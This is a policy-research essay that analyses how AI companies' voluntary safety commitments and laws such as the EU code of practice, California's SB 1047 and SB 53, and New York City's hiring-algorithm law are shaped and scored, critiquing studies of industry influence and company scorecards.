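The drug law differs from Anthropic's pledge in who decides. A drug company had to persuade an outside agency, which could refuse. Its American competitors faced the same rule, so a company that ran careful trials did not lose the market to one that skipped them. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are close to this. Version 3.0 of its policy says they would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are good enough. Anthropic has therefore described something like the 1962 arrangement as the solution to the problem that led it to drop its pledge.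 A better test of its sincerity than the policy's wording is whether it will support a law that creates such a body.

We can't tell from one successful law how often reforms succeed. This section includes it because it worked, just as Gallagher and Frimpong chose cases in which something had gone wrong. A fairer study would list the commitments that companies made in a given year, such as those at the Seoul AI summit in 2024, and trace each one, including those that nobody has complained about.

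Researchers would also need better records than AI companies now publish. The history of the drug law is unusually clear partly because Kefauver's subcommittee could subpoena company files, and because firms that challenged the agency had to argue in open court. The committee chairs who have promised to investigate AI companies in the new Congress will also be able to subpoena documents. Anthropic's board minutes from early 2026 would be a sensible place to start.

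## Evidence that industry shapes the rules

Board minutes can show why a company changed a policy. Measuring how often companies' habits and wishes end up in the law requires a large set of legal decisions and a consistent way to score them. No such set exists for frontier AI, but American researchers built one for employment law.

### A thousand court opinions

Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity predicts that judges will come to accept an employer's policies as proof that it obeyed the law. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested this on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment-discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same opinions to study who won.

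The researchers searched Westlaw, a legal database that tries to include every federal decision, and found about 51,000 opinions from the district courts, which try cases, and the circuit courts, which hear appeals. They put the opinions in date order and selected every fiftieth. If an opinion did not decide a discrimination claim on its merits, they moved on to the next one. Law students with at least 100 hours of training read each selected opinion and recorded how the judge treated 45 kinds of organisational structure, such as anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and formal performance reviews.

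The main measure was "deference", which meant that a judge treated a structure as evidence that the employer had not discriminated, either without asking whether the structure worked or despite strong evidence that it didn't. If the judge examined the structure even briefly, the opinion didn't count as deferential, so the total is probably too low.

In *Leopold v. Baccarat*, a New York case from 2000, a woman said her supervisor had harassed her. Her employer's complaints procedure required her to report first to that same supervisor and gave no guarantee against retaliation. The court acknowledged that the procedure had flaws but ruled for the employer because "any reasonable policy will do". By contrast, in a 1986 case about a power company's rule against employing relatives, the judge checked how the company had used the rule instead of deferring to the company. The judge ruled for the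 woman who sued, since the company had ignored the rule for many men whose wives worked there and invoked it against her only after she complained.

District court judges deferred to at least one structure in 20 to 30 per cent of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s, and in more than 35 per cent by 1999. The change was larger in the circuit courts, where the researchers found no deference before 1980 but found it in almost 30 per cent of opinions by the mid-1990s.

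Employees were also more likely to lose when judges deferred to employers' structures. In Krieger and colleagues' statistical model, each structure a judge deferred to cut the employee's odds of winning anything by about two-thirds, while each structure the judge had examined and found adequate cut them by about 70 per cent. Employers therefore gained nearly as much from a policy nobody had examined as from one a judge had examined and approved. Judges deferred to almost twice as many structures as they examined and approved.

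A judge could decide for the employer first and mention the policy afterwards. Krieger and colleagues accept that written opinions can't settle this, but two of their results make deliberate pretext less likely. The pattern was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. It also held when employers asked for a ruling without a trial, a stage at which judges may not draw inferences against the employee. The mix of cases may also have changed over the years. In *The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, a favourable review of Edelman's book, Dobbin (2018) notes that employers' lawyers quickly settle cases that might set a bad precedent for them. If they got better at this, employers would win more of the remaining cases, whatever judges thought of grievance procedures. That could explain some of the employers' growing success, though it explains less well why judges stopped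 examining the procedures.

Judges deferred most when employees had little power and when the case depended on something nobody could observe directly, such as the employer's intent. A model's alignment is also hard to observe, so a court may be tempted to accept an AI company's procedures as evidence that its model is aligned.

Some of the structures worked. Krieger and colleagues cite research by Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly which found that employers with specific goals, and accountability for meeting them, hired and promoted more women and minority managers. Diversity training and networking programmes had little effect. The harm came from judges who treated the effective and ineffective structures alike.

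In Dobbin's account, judges first mentioned employers' procedures occasionally, then found them relevant, and finally accepted them as a defence. This didn't require lobbying, and the text of the Civil Rights Act's ban on discrimination could have stayed the same throughout. A researcher who looked only for signs of companies' influence on a statute's text would have missed the change, and might miss the same process under an AI law.

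### Experts' lists and newspaper counts

Researchers who study industry influence on AI rules have instead used expert interviews and news reports. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about industry influence in the United States. The experts mainly feared that this influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that served some goals at the expense of others. They most often named six channels of influence.

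| Channel | What it means | Experts who named it, of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Influencing which problems and remedies officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Pressing officials for particular policies | 13 |
| Academic capture | Steering research through money, data or jobs | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what officials and the public learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Gaining influence because officials admire the industry's people | 7 |
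| Media capture | Shaping how journalists cover AI | 7 |

These numbers reflect what the interviewed experts were worried about in 2024. They don't show that agenda-setting had twice the effect of media capture, because an expert could name a channel even if it had never changed a rule. The interviews also predate both the final EU code and SB 53.

Public records offer some evidence of agenda-setting. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, and reports that the 21 witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Senators who hear mostly from developers may come to see AI's problems as developers do. To show that this shaped legislation, researchers would still need to find that view in a bill and establish that the senators did not already hold it.

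In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture, including lobbying, bribery, hype and the revolving door between government and industry. They searched 100 news articles for these mechanisms and found 249 reported instances.

The researchers picked 25 articles at random from 100 that colleagues had shared in a private discussion forum, a collection already focused on regulation and industry influence. For the other 75, they searched Google News around the last negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, which produced 24,629 results. They kept only those from Reuters, which an earlier analysis had rated the most reliable of 11,520 news sites. They then narrowed these by headline to 181 and sampled 75 across the period.

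The choice of articles made a large difference. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the forum articles but 3 per cent of the Reuters ones, and the revolving door in 24 per cent and 5 per cent respectively. Reuters reporters may have overlooked a lot of lobbying, which rarely makes news on the day of a summit, or the forum's members may have shared the articles that alarmed them most. Either way, the frequencies describe news coverage and can't show how much lobbying took place.

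Two members of the team coded each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles, shared at least one for another 44, and shared none for the remaining 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped any label they could not agree on. In one article, about a partnership between the French AI company Mistral and a German defence start-up, one coder had seen economic coercion of a government and the other had not. The team decided that coercion required an explicit threat and removed the label. This is a sensible way to develop a list, but the final count depends on discussions among the people who wrote the list, so another team could well get a different count.

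Some of the 27 mechanisms are also not capture in the sense of directing regulation towards the industry's interests. One of the most common was disregard for existing law, such as copyright or privacy law. Breaking a law may do serious harm, but it does not change the law. The researchers also recorded the claim that regulation stifles innovation, found in 16 articles, as a narrative that justifies capture. The claim is true of some regulations, and making it about those is not capture.

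Birhane and colleagues state that their study "does not seek to quantify the extent to which capture occurs", or the mechanisms and narratives that cause it. Anyone who cites the study's 249 instances should include this caveat. It is also in tension with the paper's appeal to treat capture as an emergency, because the urgency of the problem depends on its extent. The list of instances is more useful than the count because it gives investigators specific cases to examine, such as the career of Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who became an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder in it.

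### Comparing drafts

A better method is to examine the rules themselves. Companies publish position papers and write to legislators, and many drafters publish successive versions of their text, so a researcher can trace a single request from a company's letter to the final rule.

1. Collect the dated requests of every company that took part, and those of its opponents.
2. List each change between one draft and the next, and mark whether it makes a duty stricter, weaker or merely clearer.
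3. Match the changes to the requests, and record the requests that the drafters refused.
4. Find out whether anyone else had asked for the same change earlier, and what reason the drafters gave.
5. Check whether the change survived in the final rule.

Counting the requests that regulators refused matters because a lobbyist who asks for forty changes will probably get a few of them by chance. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee took this approach in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), which examined more than 30 US federal rules and almost 1,700 public comments on them. Agencies moved their final rules towards what business commenters had requested, while other commenters had no comparable influence. Comparing texts can't rule out that businesses sometimes had the better arguments, but the study did measure changes in the rules and not just efforts to change them.

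Identical wording is especially strong evidence of where a clause came from. In 2013, the volunteer-built website LobbyPlag showed that members of the European Parliament had copied passages from companies' lobbying papers into their proposed amendments to the EU's data protection law. Yet the regulation that the EU adopted three years later was still among the strictest privacy laws in the world, so looking only at the amendments would have given the wrong impression of the outcome.

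#### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act sets out general duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, and leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. A company can show that it complies with the Act by signing the code or in some other way. Independent experts chaired the drafting, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final code appeared in July 2025.

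Companies had better access than most other participants. The Act allowed the Commission to invite model providers to help draw up the code, and gave civil society groups the lesser role of supporting the process. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025) that the providers had their own workshops with the chairs. This access gave providers an opportunity to shape the code, but evidence of whether they succeeded has to come from the drafts.

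Birhane and colleagues repeat another source's charge that the code became weaker at each stage until its protections for human rights were optional. The drafts partly support this: the protection against discrimination is clearly weaker in the final code than in the first draft, but "optional" is a little too strong. In the first draft, every signatory that made one of the most capable models had to assess large-scale discrimination as a "systemic risk". By the third, discrimination had moved to a list of further risks that companies could consider. The final code names four risks that these signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights. A company therefore has to consider discrimination, but it decides for itself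 whether its model poses a systemic risk of that kind.

The companies may not have caused the change. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and a crude model can discriminate among job applicants as easily as an advanced one. The chairs could have moved discrimination for that reason alone. But the Act's preamble mentions harmful bias and discrimination when it describes systemic risks, so the definition did not require the move. The written comments on the drafts would help to determine the cause, but most participants' comments are not public. If several companies asked for this change between the first and third drafts, and the chairs had shown no doubts before then, industry influence would be the better explanation.

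By contrast, the code kept its requirement for third-party testing after Google publicly complained about it in early 2025. The third draft, which came out after the complaints, and the final code both tell companies to have outsiders assess the riskiest models before release. A company may skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. Those exceptions could come to cover many models, particularly while evaluators are scarce. Still, a simple account of capture would not predict that the drafters would keep a duty that a powerful company had attacked.

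Much of the code describes things that companies already claimed to do. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues compared the third draft's safety section with the public documents of more than a dozen companies. For most of the measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. They did not claim that the companies complied, and a relevant passage can commit a company to much less than a duty would. For example, "We work with external testers" might refer to two models out of ten, chosen by the company. Still, the overlap is large enough that the code's length is a poor measure of what it changed.

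Meta refused to sign, saying that the code went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it. As with the White House accord, a signature is weak evidence either way. Meta's refusal suggests that the code would have burdened it, but Meta could have been objecting to the copyright chapter rather than the safety duties.

#### From SB 1047 to SB 53

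California provides a clearer record, because its legislature publishes each version of a bill and the companies wrote open letters. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million of damage, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harms.

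In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to Wiener offering to support the bill if he amended it. The company wanted the state to punish developers for actual catastrophes instead of for poor precautions, and it opposed creating a new agency for frontier models. In August the legislature dropped the agency and sharply limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm occurred, although the state could still go to court over an imminent threat to public safety. Wiener said the amendments addressed Anthropic's core concerns.

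That is about as strong as evidence from text comparison gets. A company made a dated request, the text changed in that direction within weeks, and the sponsor said why. This proves influence, but not that the influence hurt the public. Anthropic argued that officials did not yet know enough to prescribe precautions in advance, and people with no financial stake in the company could agree. AI companies also disagreed about the bill. Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it and Elon Musk supported it.

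Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The two bills differ much more in their duties than in their thresholds, so his stated objection can't fully explain why he rejected one and accepted the other.

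| | SB 1047, as the legislature passed it | SB 53 | Leading developers before SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required before training, with contents set partly by the bill | Required and published, but the company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards | Most had published one |
| Release of dangerous models | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No general ban | Some had promised to hold such models back |
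| Full shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No requirement | No common public standard |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Company must describe how it uses outside assessors | Some outside testing, but no regular audit of compliance |
| Safety incidents | Report to the state within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | No regular reports to a state |
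| Breaking its own plan | State can sue in some cases | Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | Mostly a matter of reputation |

SB 53 is far closer to existing practice than SB 1047 was. Its central duty is to publish a framework, which most of the leading companies already did. The other duties are newer. They include giving the state regular summaries of the risks from models that a company uses only internally, protecting whistleblowers, and making no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The statute therefore goes beyond what the companies had already put on paper, but it omits the parts of SB 1047 that would have let the state overrule a company's judgement about a release.

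An expert group that Newsom had convened after the veto published a draft report in March 2025 and recommended transparency, whistleblower protection and incident reporting in June. On 7 July Anthropic published a proposal for a transparency law with published safety frameworks, whistleblower protection and a ban on lying about compliance. Two days later Wiener announced that he was expanding SB 53, until then mainly a bill about whistleblowers and public computing, into a transparency law with much the same elements as Anthropic's proposal. The July dates alone would suggest that Anthropic influenced the bill, but Wiener said he was following the expert group. Anthropic may have been following it too, or may have influenced it, since companies could comment on the draft. Two texts can resemble each other because both borrowed from a third, so the method has to include documents from people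 outside the industry.

Later evidence on SB 53 is mixed. The July version required annual outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement before the final vote. To show that companies weakened the bill, a researcher would first need to find out who asked for the removal. In August, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a company as complying with California's rules if it had signed the EU code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law contains only a much narrower provision that lets the state accept some federal rules on incident reporting in place of its own.

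### When a law copies existing practice

A law may closely match what companies already did for at least three reasons. The companies may have persuaded legislators to require nothing new. Legislators may have looked for safeguards that worked and found them at the companies, as building codes often adopt what careful builders already do. Or legislators may have known that the law would change little at the best companies and wanted to hold the others to the same standard.

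Anthropic gave the last of these reasons when it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. It said the bill would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed, and that without a law companies might cut back on safety and disclosure as competition grew. The argument is reasonable, but we would also expect it from a company whose competitors would bear more of the cost of complying.

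To separate the explanations, researchers should measure the overlap between a law and existing practice company by company. Suppose a law contains 20 duties, and one developer already performs 16 of them while another performs 5. The overlap is 80 per cent for the first company and 25 per cent for the second, which would have to take on 15 new duties. An industry average would hide this difference. If the overlap is close to 100 per cent even for the most careless company, the law has made existing practice binding but required almost nothing new of anyone.

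By this test, SB 53 probably required a little more of the late starters. xAI had published a draft framework in February 2025 and missed its own May deadline for a revised version. It released the revision in August, after the EU code had come out and while SB 53 was still moving through the legislature. The pending bill may have sped up the release, or xAI may just have finished late.

When a company's promises become enforceable, it loses the option of quietly ignoring them, even if it doesn't have to add any new ones. The weakness of SB 53 is that a company can avoid this loss by promising less. The law requires a large developer to follow its own framework, but the developer can make material changes as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company is also more likely to break demanding promises than vague ones. Anthropic's decision to satisfy the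 law with a separate and reportedly much thinner document fits this incentive, though the company may have had another reason. A minimum standard for what frameworks must contain would remove much of the incentive, because no developer could promise less than the standard requires.

Critics who oppose such laws also argue that a weak law can displace a stronger one, an argument with a precedent in employment law. According to Dobbin, Edelman asked whether Americans might have been better off if the Civil Rights Act had failed in 1964, since activists might have gone on to win a stronger one. Something stronger was possible, because for a time in the 1970s the federal government set standards for its contractors and enforced them. SB 53 could also have displaced a stronger law, but California's governor had already vetoed a stronger bill. Anyone who makes this argument about SB 53 needs to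 explain how a better law would have got past the same governor a year later, or why it was worth waiting for his successor.

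## Scoring companies against their promises

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own safety framework, so someone has to check whether it does. Researchers and campaign groups have been checking AI companies' voluntary promises for several years, usually by turning the promises into a list of questions and giving each company points or grades for the answers. Critics and companies should both be careful about citing these scores as proof that promises were empty or kept, because a company can earn points without changing anything it does, or lose them because it didn't publicly describe work it had done.

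### The 2023 White House commitments

Fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to red-team their models (attack them in search of dangerous behaviour) and to protect their model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies against these commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

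1. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording.
2. They searched for documents that the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and news reports.
3. Two of the researchers separately scored each company on each indicator, 480 scores in all.
4. The whole team discussed the scores on which those two disagreed and chose a final one.

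The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6 per cent. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, which is a little generous. About 53 per cent of the final scores were a yes, and two people who each said yes at that rate would agree on about half the scores by chance. The usual correction for chance gives about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the commitments' vague wording. For example, it is hard to say what a company must do to keep a promise to work on "protecting children".

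OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83.3 per cent, and Apple came last with 4, or 13.3 per cent. The mean score was 53.3 per cent. Because 117 scores were disputed, we can't conclude anything from OpenAI's one-point lead over Anthropic, but the gap between OpenAI and Apple is far too large to come from scoring disagreements.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74.4 per cent, against 40.7 per cent for the other ten companies. Membership could earn a company two of the 30 points, because two indicators concerned sharing information with other companies. That explains at most 7 percentage points of the 34-point gap. The members also build many of the most advanced models, which the commitments were written for.

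Wang and colleagues also found that early signatories scored higher. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 per cent, while the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6 per cent. But six of the July signatories make up the Forum, and the seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7 per cent, below the September average. Signing early therefore seems to matter much less than being one of those six companies.

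### Points that companies earned without acting

Eight of the 16 companies made no models that produce sound or images, so the promise to label such content did not apply to them. All eight still received full marks for it. Anthropic got 4 of its 24 points this way. Without those four indicators, it would have scored 20 out of 26, or 77 per cent instead of 80.

Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, gained much more. It received four points for labelling content, which its models don't produce, and three for protecting model weights, because it did not appear to develop frontier models. Those seven points were half its total. Palantir scored 30 per cent on the 23 indicators that applied to it, but its published score is 47 per cent.

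Palantir's points probably also explain an inconsistency in the paper. The abstract gives an average of 17 per cent for model-weight security, but the results section gives 22.9 per cent. The detailed scores add up to 11 of 48 possible points, or 22.9 per cent. Without Palantir's three automatic points, the total is 8 of 48, or 17 per cent. Either average is worryingly low, but the smaller one better reflects how companies protect their weights.

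A zero in the study means that the researchers found too little public evidence, and doesn't necessarily mean that the company broke its promise. Salesforce, for example, reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but received no point for them because its account didn't show that they covered the risks named in the commitment, though they may have. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Companies also have a good reason not to disclose how they guard model weights, since a detailed description would help a thief.

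Scoring can also give a company too much credit. Meta received its point for protecting children because it had partnerships with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers had decided to credit constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them. They applied this rule consistently, but it is poorly suited to detecting symbolic compliance.

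The scores also don't measure additionality, meaning what changed because of the promises. Wang and colleagues raise this problem and recommend that companies report what they changed because of a commitment. Their search went back to the start of 2023, about six months before the first companies signed. OpenAI received points for a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to report flaws, which it had launched in April 2023. The source for Salesforce's point on protecting children dates from 2019. Every company earned a point for describing what its models could do, but the researchers note that market forces already encourage this, since companies have to tell customers what they are selling.

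Researchers could fix much of this with little effort by marking each promise as kept, broken, undocumented or inapplicable, and recording when each practice began. Readers could then discount most practices that began before the company signed.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Measuring whether companies are improving requires more than one scorecard. The Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored AI developers three times on what they disclose about their main models. Two of the researchers behind the White House study also help produce the index. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports the third round and describes the earlier two.

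| Edition | Companies | Main source of evidence | Indicators | Mean score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers' own search | Original 100 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports that companies wrote for the index | Same 100 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Reports from seven companies, and the researchers' search for six | New set of 100 | 41 | 95 |

The mean score rose sharply and then fell most of the way back, but the method changed both times, so these shifts may not reflect changes in transparency alone. In 2024 companies could publish new information in the reports they wrote for the index, and each did so on an average of 16.6 indicators, which accounts for much of the rise. This was a real gain in disclosure that the index helped to cause, so a campaign to make companies more open did change what they did. But it doesn't show whether the companies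 would have become more open without being asked.

The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the researchers rewrote the indicators. They added some on how companies acquire data, how people use the models and how companies monitor them after release, and they raised the standard for several indicators, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Four of the 13 companies were also new, including xAI and Midjourney, which tied for last place with 14 points each.

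Six companies that the researchers had also scored in 2024 lost points, so new companies can't account for the whole fall. Amazon lost 2, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Mistral wrote a report for the index in 2024 but not in 2025, which may account for many of the points it lost. Meta and OpenAI did submit reports, so their losses must be due to less disclosure, harder questions or both.

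The best evidence of a real decline is a company no longer disclosing something it used to disclose. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computation, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. That comparison holds however the rest of the index changed. A fuller test would also score the 2025 evidence under the 2024 indicators. The difference between the two 2025 scores would show how much of the fall came from the new indicators.

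Other publications have treated the scores as a continuous trend even though the criteria changed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) states that transparency "declined in 2025 after improving the previous year". *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), from the Brazilian business magazine Exame, led with the fall but warned readers that the criteria had changed.

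The order of the companies also depends on the questions. In the White House study, the Frontier Model Forum's six members took the first six places. In the 2025 transparency index, the five members included all finished in the middle, while IBM, which had scored only 53 per cent on the White House commitments, came first with 95 points. Wan and colleagues suggest that the large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a very high one. If so, an index can push the most secretive companies towards the middle but won't do much to move those already there.

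### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their disclosures. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the fourth edition, its staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on nine companies and 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, although not every expert graded every area. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual grades confidential.

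| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer score (highest possible 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

OpenAI's apparent decline is tiny. A C+ begins at 2.3, and the company missed it by 0.02. The text of the index still describes its grade as a C+.

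xAI's decline is much larger but has several possible causes. The institute had added indicators on military work and on how companies respond to safety incidents, and reviewers criticised xAI over reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors. In the same edition, xAI failed to answer the institute's survey for the first time, and answering it is itself one of the indicators. The grade therefore combines possible harm, refusal to answer and new questions. The first of these matters most for judging a company's conduct, and the overall grade does not isolate it.

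Thirty-five of the institute's 37 indicators carry over from the winter edition, and only one of the seven reviewers is new. Comparisons over a longer period are weaker. The first edition, in 2024, covered six companies and gave Anthropic the top grade of C, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. The winter edition covered eight, and five leading companies took part in its survey for the first time, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), written for the institute. Anthropic's rise from C to C+ could reflect better conduct, fuller survey answers or a different panel of reviewers.

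Some of the indicators also measure agreement with the institute's views. One of the ten information-sharing indicators asks whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A company could publish everything it knows about its models and still do badly on that indicator. The institute acknowledges its main limitation, which is that it usually can't tell poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume that companies' official reports are true.

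The individual findings are more useful than the grades. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished their work only after "some period of broad internal use" of the model. Such testing can't protect against anything the model does inside the company before the testing is finished. No other company described how its outside testing related to internal use, so the others may have done the same or worse. OpenAI was criticised partly because it answered the question. If a company only loses credit for being candid, it will have less reason to answer next time.

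Reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's framework received a B−, the highest grade in that area, because it was more detailed than the others. The lost pledge may matter more than the added detail in judging whether a company's promises will restrain it, but an averaged grade can't show this.

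### Grades for safety frameworks

Researchers have also graded the frameworks themselves. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed seven criteria and 21 indicators, and suggested applying them through surveys, audits or Delphi studies, in which experts revise their judgements after seeing one another's. Audits would be the most informative if auditors could see how the company used its framework as well as what it had published.

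Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

AI is a younger industry than aviation, which companies could cite in their defence and which Stelling and colleagues accept may partly explain the scores. But they also calculated that a company that adopted the best practices found among its peers would score 54 per cent, three times the median. Because each of those practices already appeared in at least one company's framework, a company can't easily argue that they are impossible, though it could still argue that it can't afford all of them at once.

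Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a non-profit organisation whose indicators the Future of Life Institute also used to grade frameworks. They gave Anthropic's framework 34 per cent, while the institute gave it a B−. Anthropic rewrote its policy between the two assessments, but the difference probably owes more to the grading standard, since the institute's reviewers criticised the rewrite and still gave a much more favourable grade. An absolute score therefore means little without its scale. Both groups ranked Anthropic first, which is a more reliable result than either score.

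These grades measure documents against an outside ideal, whereas Wang and colleagues measured public evidence of conduct against the companies' own promises. A company's framework grade doesn't depend on whether it follows the framework. The grades are more useful for judging SB 53, because a weak framework also weakens the law's central duty.

### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

Compulsory disclosures can be as hard to interpret as voluntary ones. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the results are public. They must also notify candidates.

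The auditor must calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations of the two. If a tool selects 40 of every 100 men and 28 of every 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 28 divided by 40, or 0.7. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 paper on auditing, notes that the rules leave much else to the auditor, including how to gain access to the tool and how to interpret the evidence. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law also does not require an employer to do anything about a disparity. An employer with a ratio of 0.7 complies fully once it publishes the figure and notifies the candidates.

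In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found bias audits from 18 employers, fewer than 5 per cent, and notices from 13. Employers that hadn't posted an audit weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and the employer decides whether its own tool does. A company whose recruiters see a score but also read each application can conclude that the law doesn't apply, and it doesn't have to tell anyone.

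An employer that has posted nothing may therefore be in any of these positions:

- It uses no such tool.
- It uses one but has decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law doesn't cover it.
- It had the tool audited but did not publish the results.
- It uses a tool that the law covers and never had it audited.

The law permits the first, and the second if the employer is right. Outsiders can't tell either from a violation, which is why Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance". Nobody knows what share of employers have a tool that the law covers, and the compliance rate depends on that share. The shares below are invented, and the calculation assumes that all 18 employers that published an audit were required to have one.

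| Share of the 391 employers that the law covers | Employers covered | Published an audit | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| 10% | 39 | 18 | 46% |
| 50% | 196 | 18 | 9% |

The same 18 audits could therefore mean that nearly every employer obeyed the law or that hardly any did.

A later audit by the New York State Comptroller suggests that some of the silence did conceal violations. In December 2025 the comptroller's office criticised the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The department had found one case of possible non-compliance among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found 17 at the same companies, according to the compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The gap shows that the department's count was unreliable, but not what share of the 32 companies broke the law, because these were only possible violations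 and one company may have had several.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective", partly because of how the department handled complaints. The department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit, according to a summary of the findings that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished. Applicants can hardly report these violations, because they often don't know that software has screened them. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to most of the recommendations.

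Better enforcement would help. The city could also require every employer above a certain size to file a signed statement saying whether it uses a tool that the law covers and explaining its answer. If one of these employers filed nothing, the city would know it was breaking the law. Investigators could check the statements of employers that denied using such a tool.

AI safety rules can have the same weakness. Anthropic's current policy requires some outside reviews only for models that the company considers "highly capable". If no such review appears, outsiders can't easily tell whether no model qualified or the company set the threshold too high. SB 53's thresholds for computation and revenue are easier to check because outsiders can estimate both.

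### Low, high and rising scores

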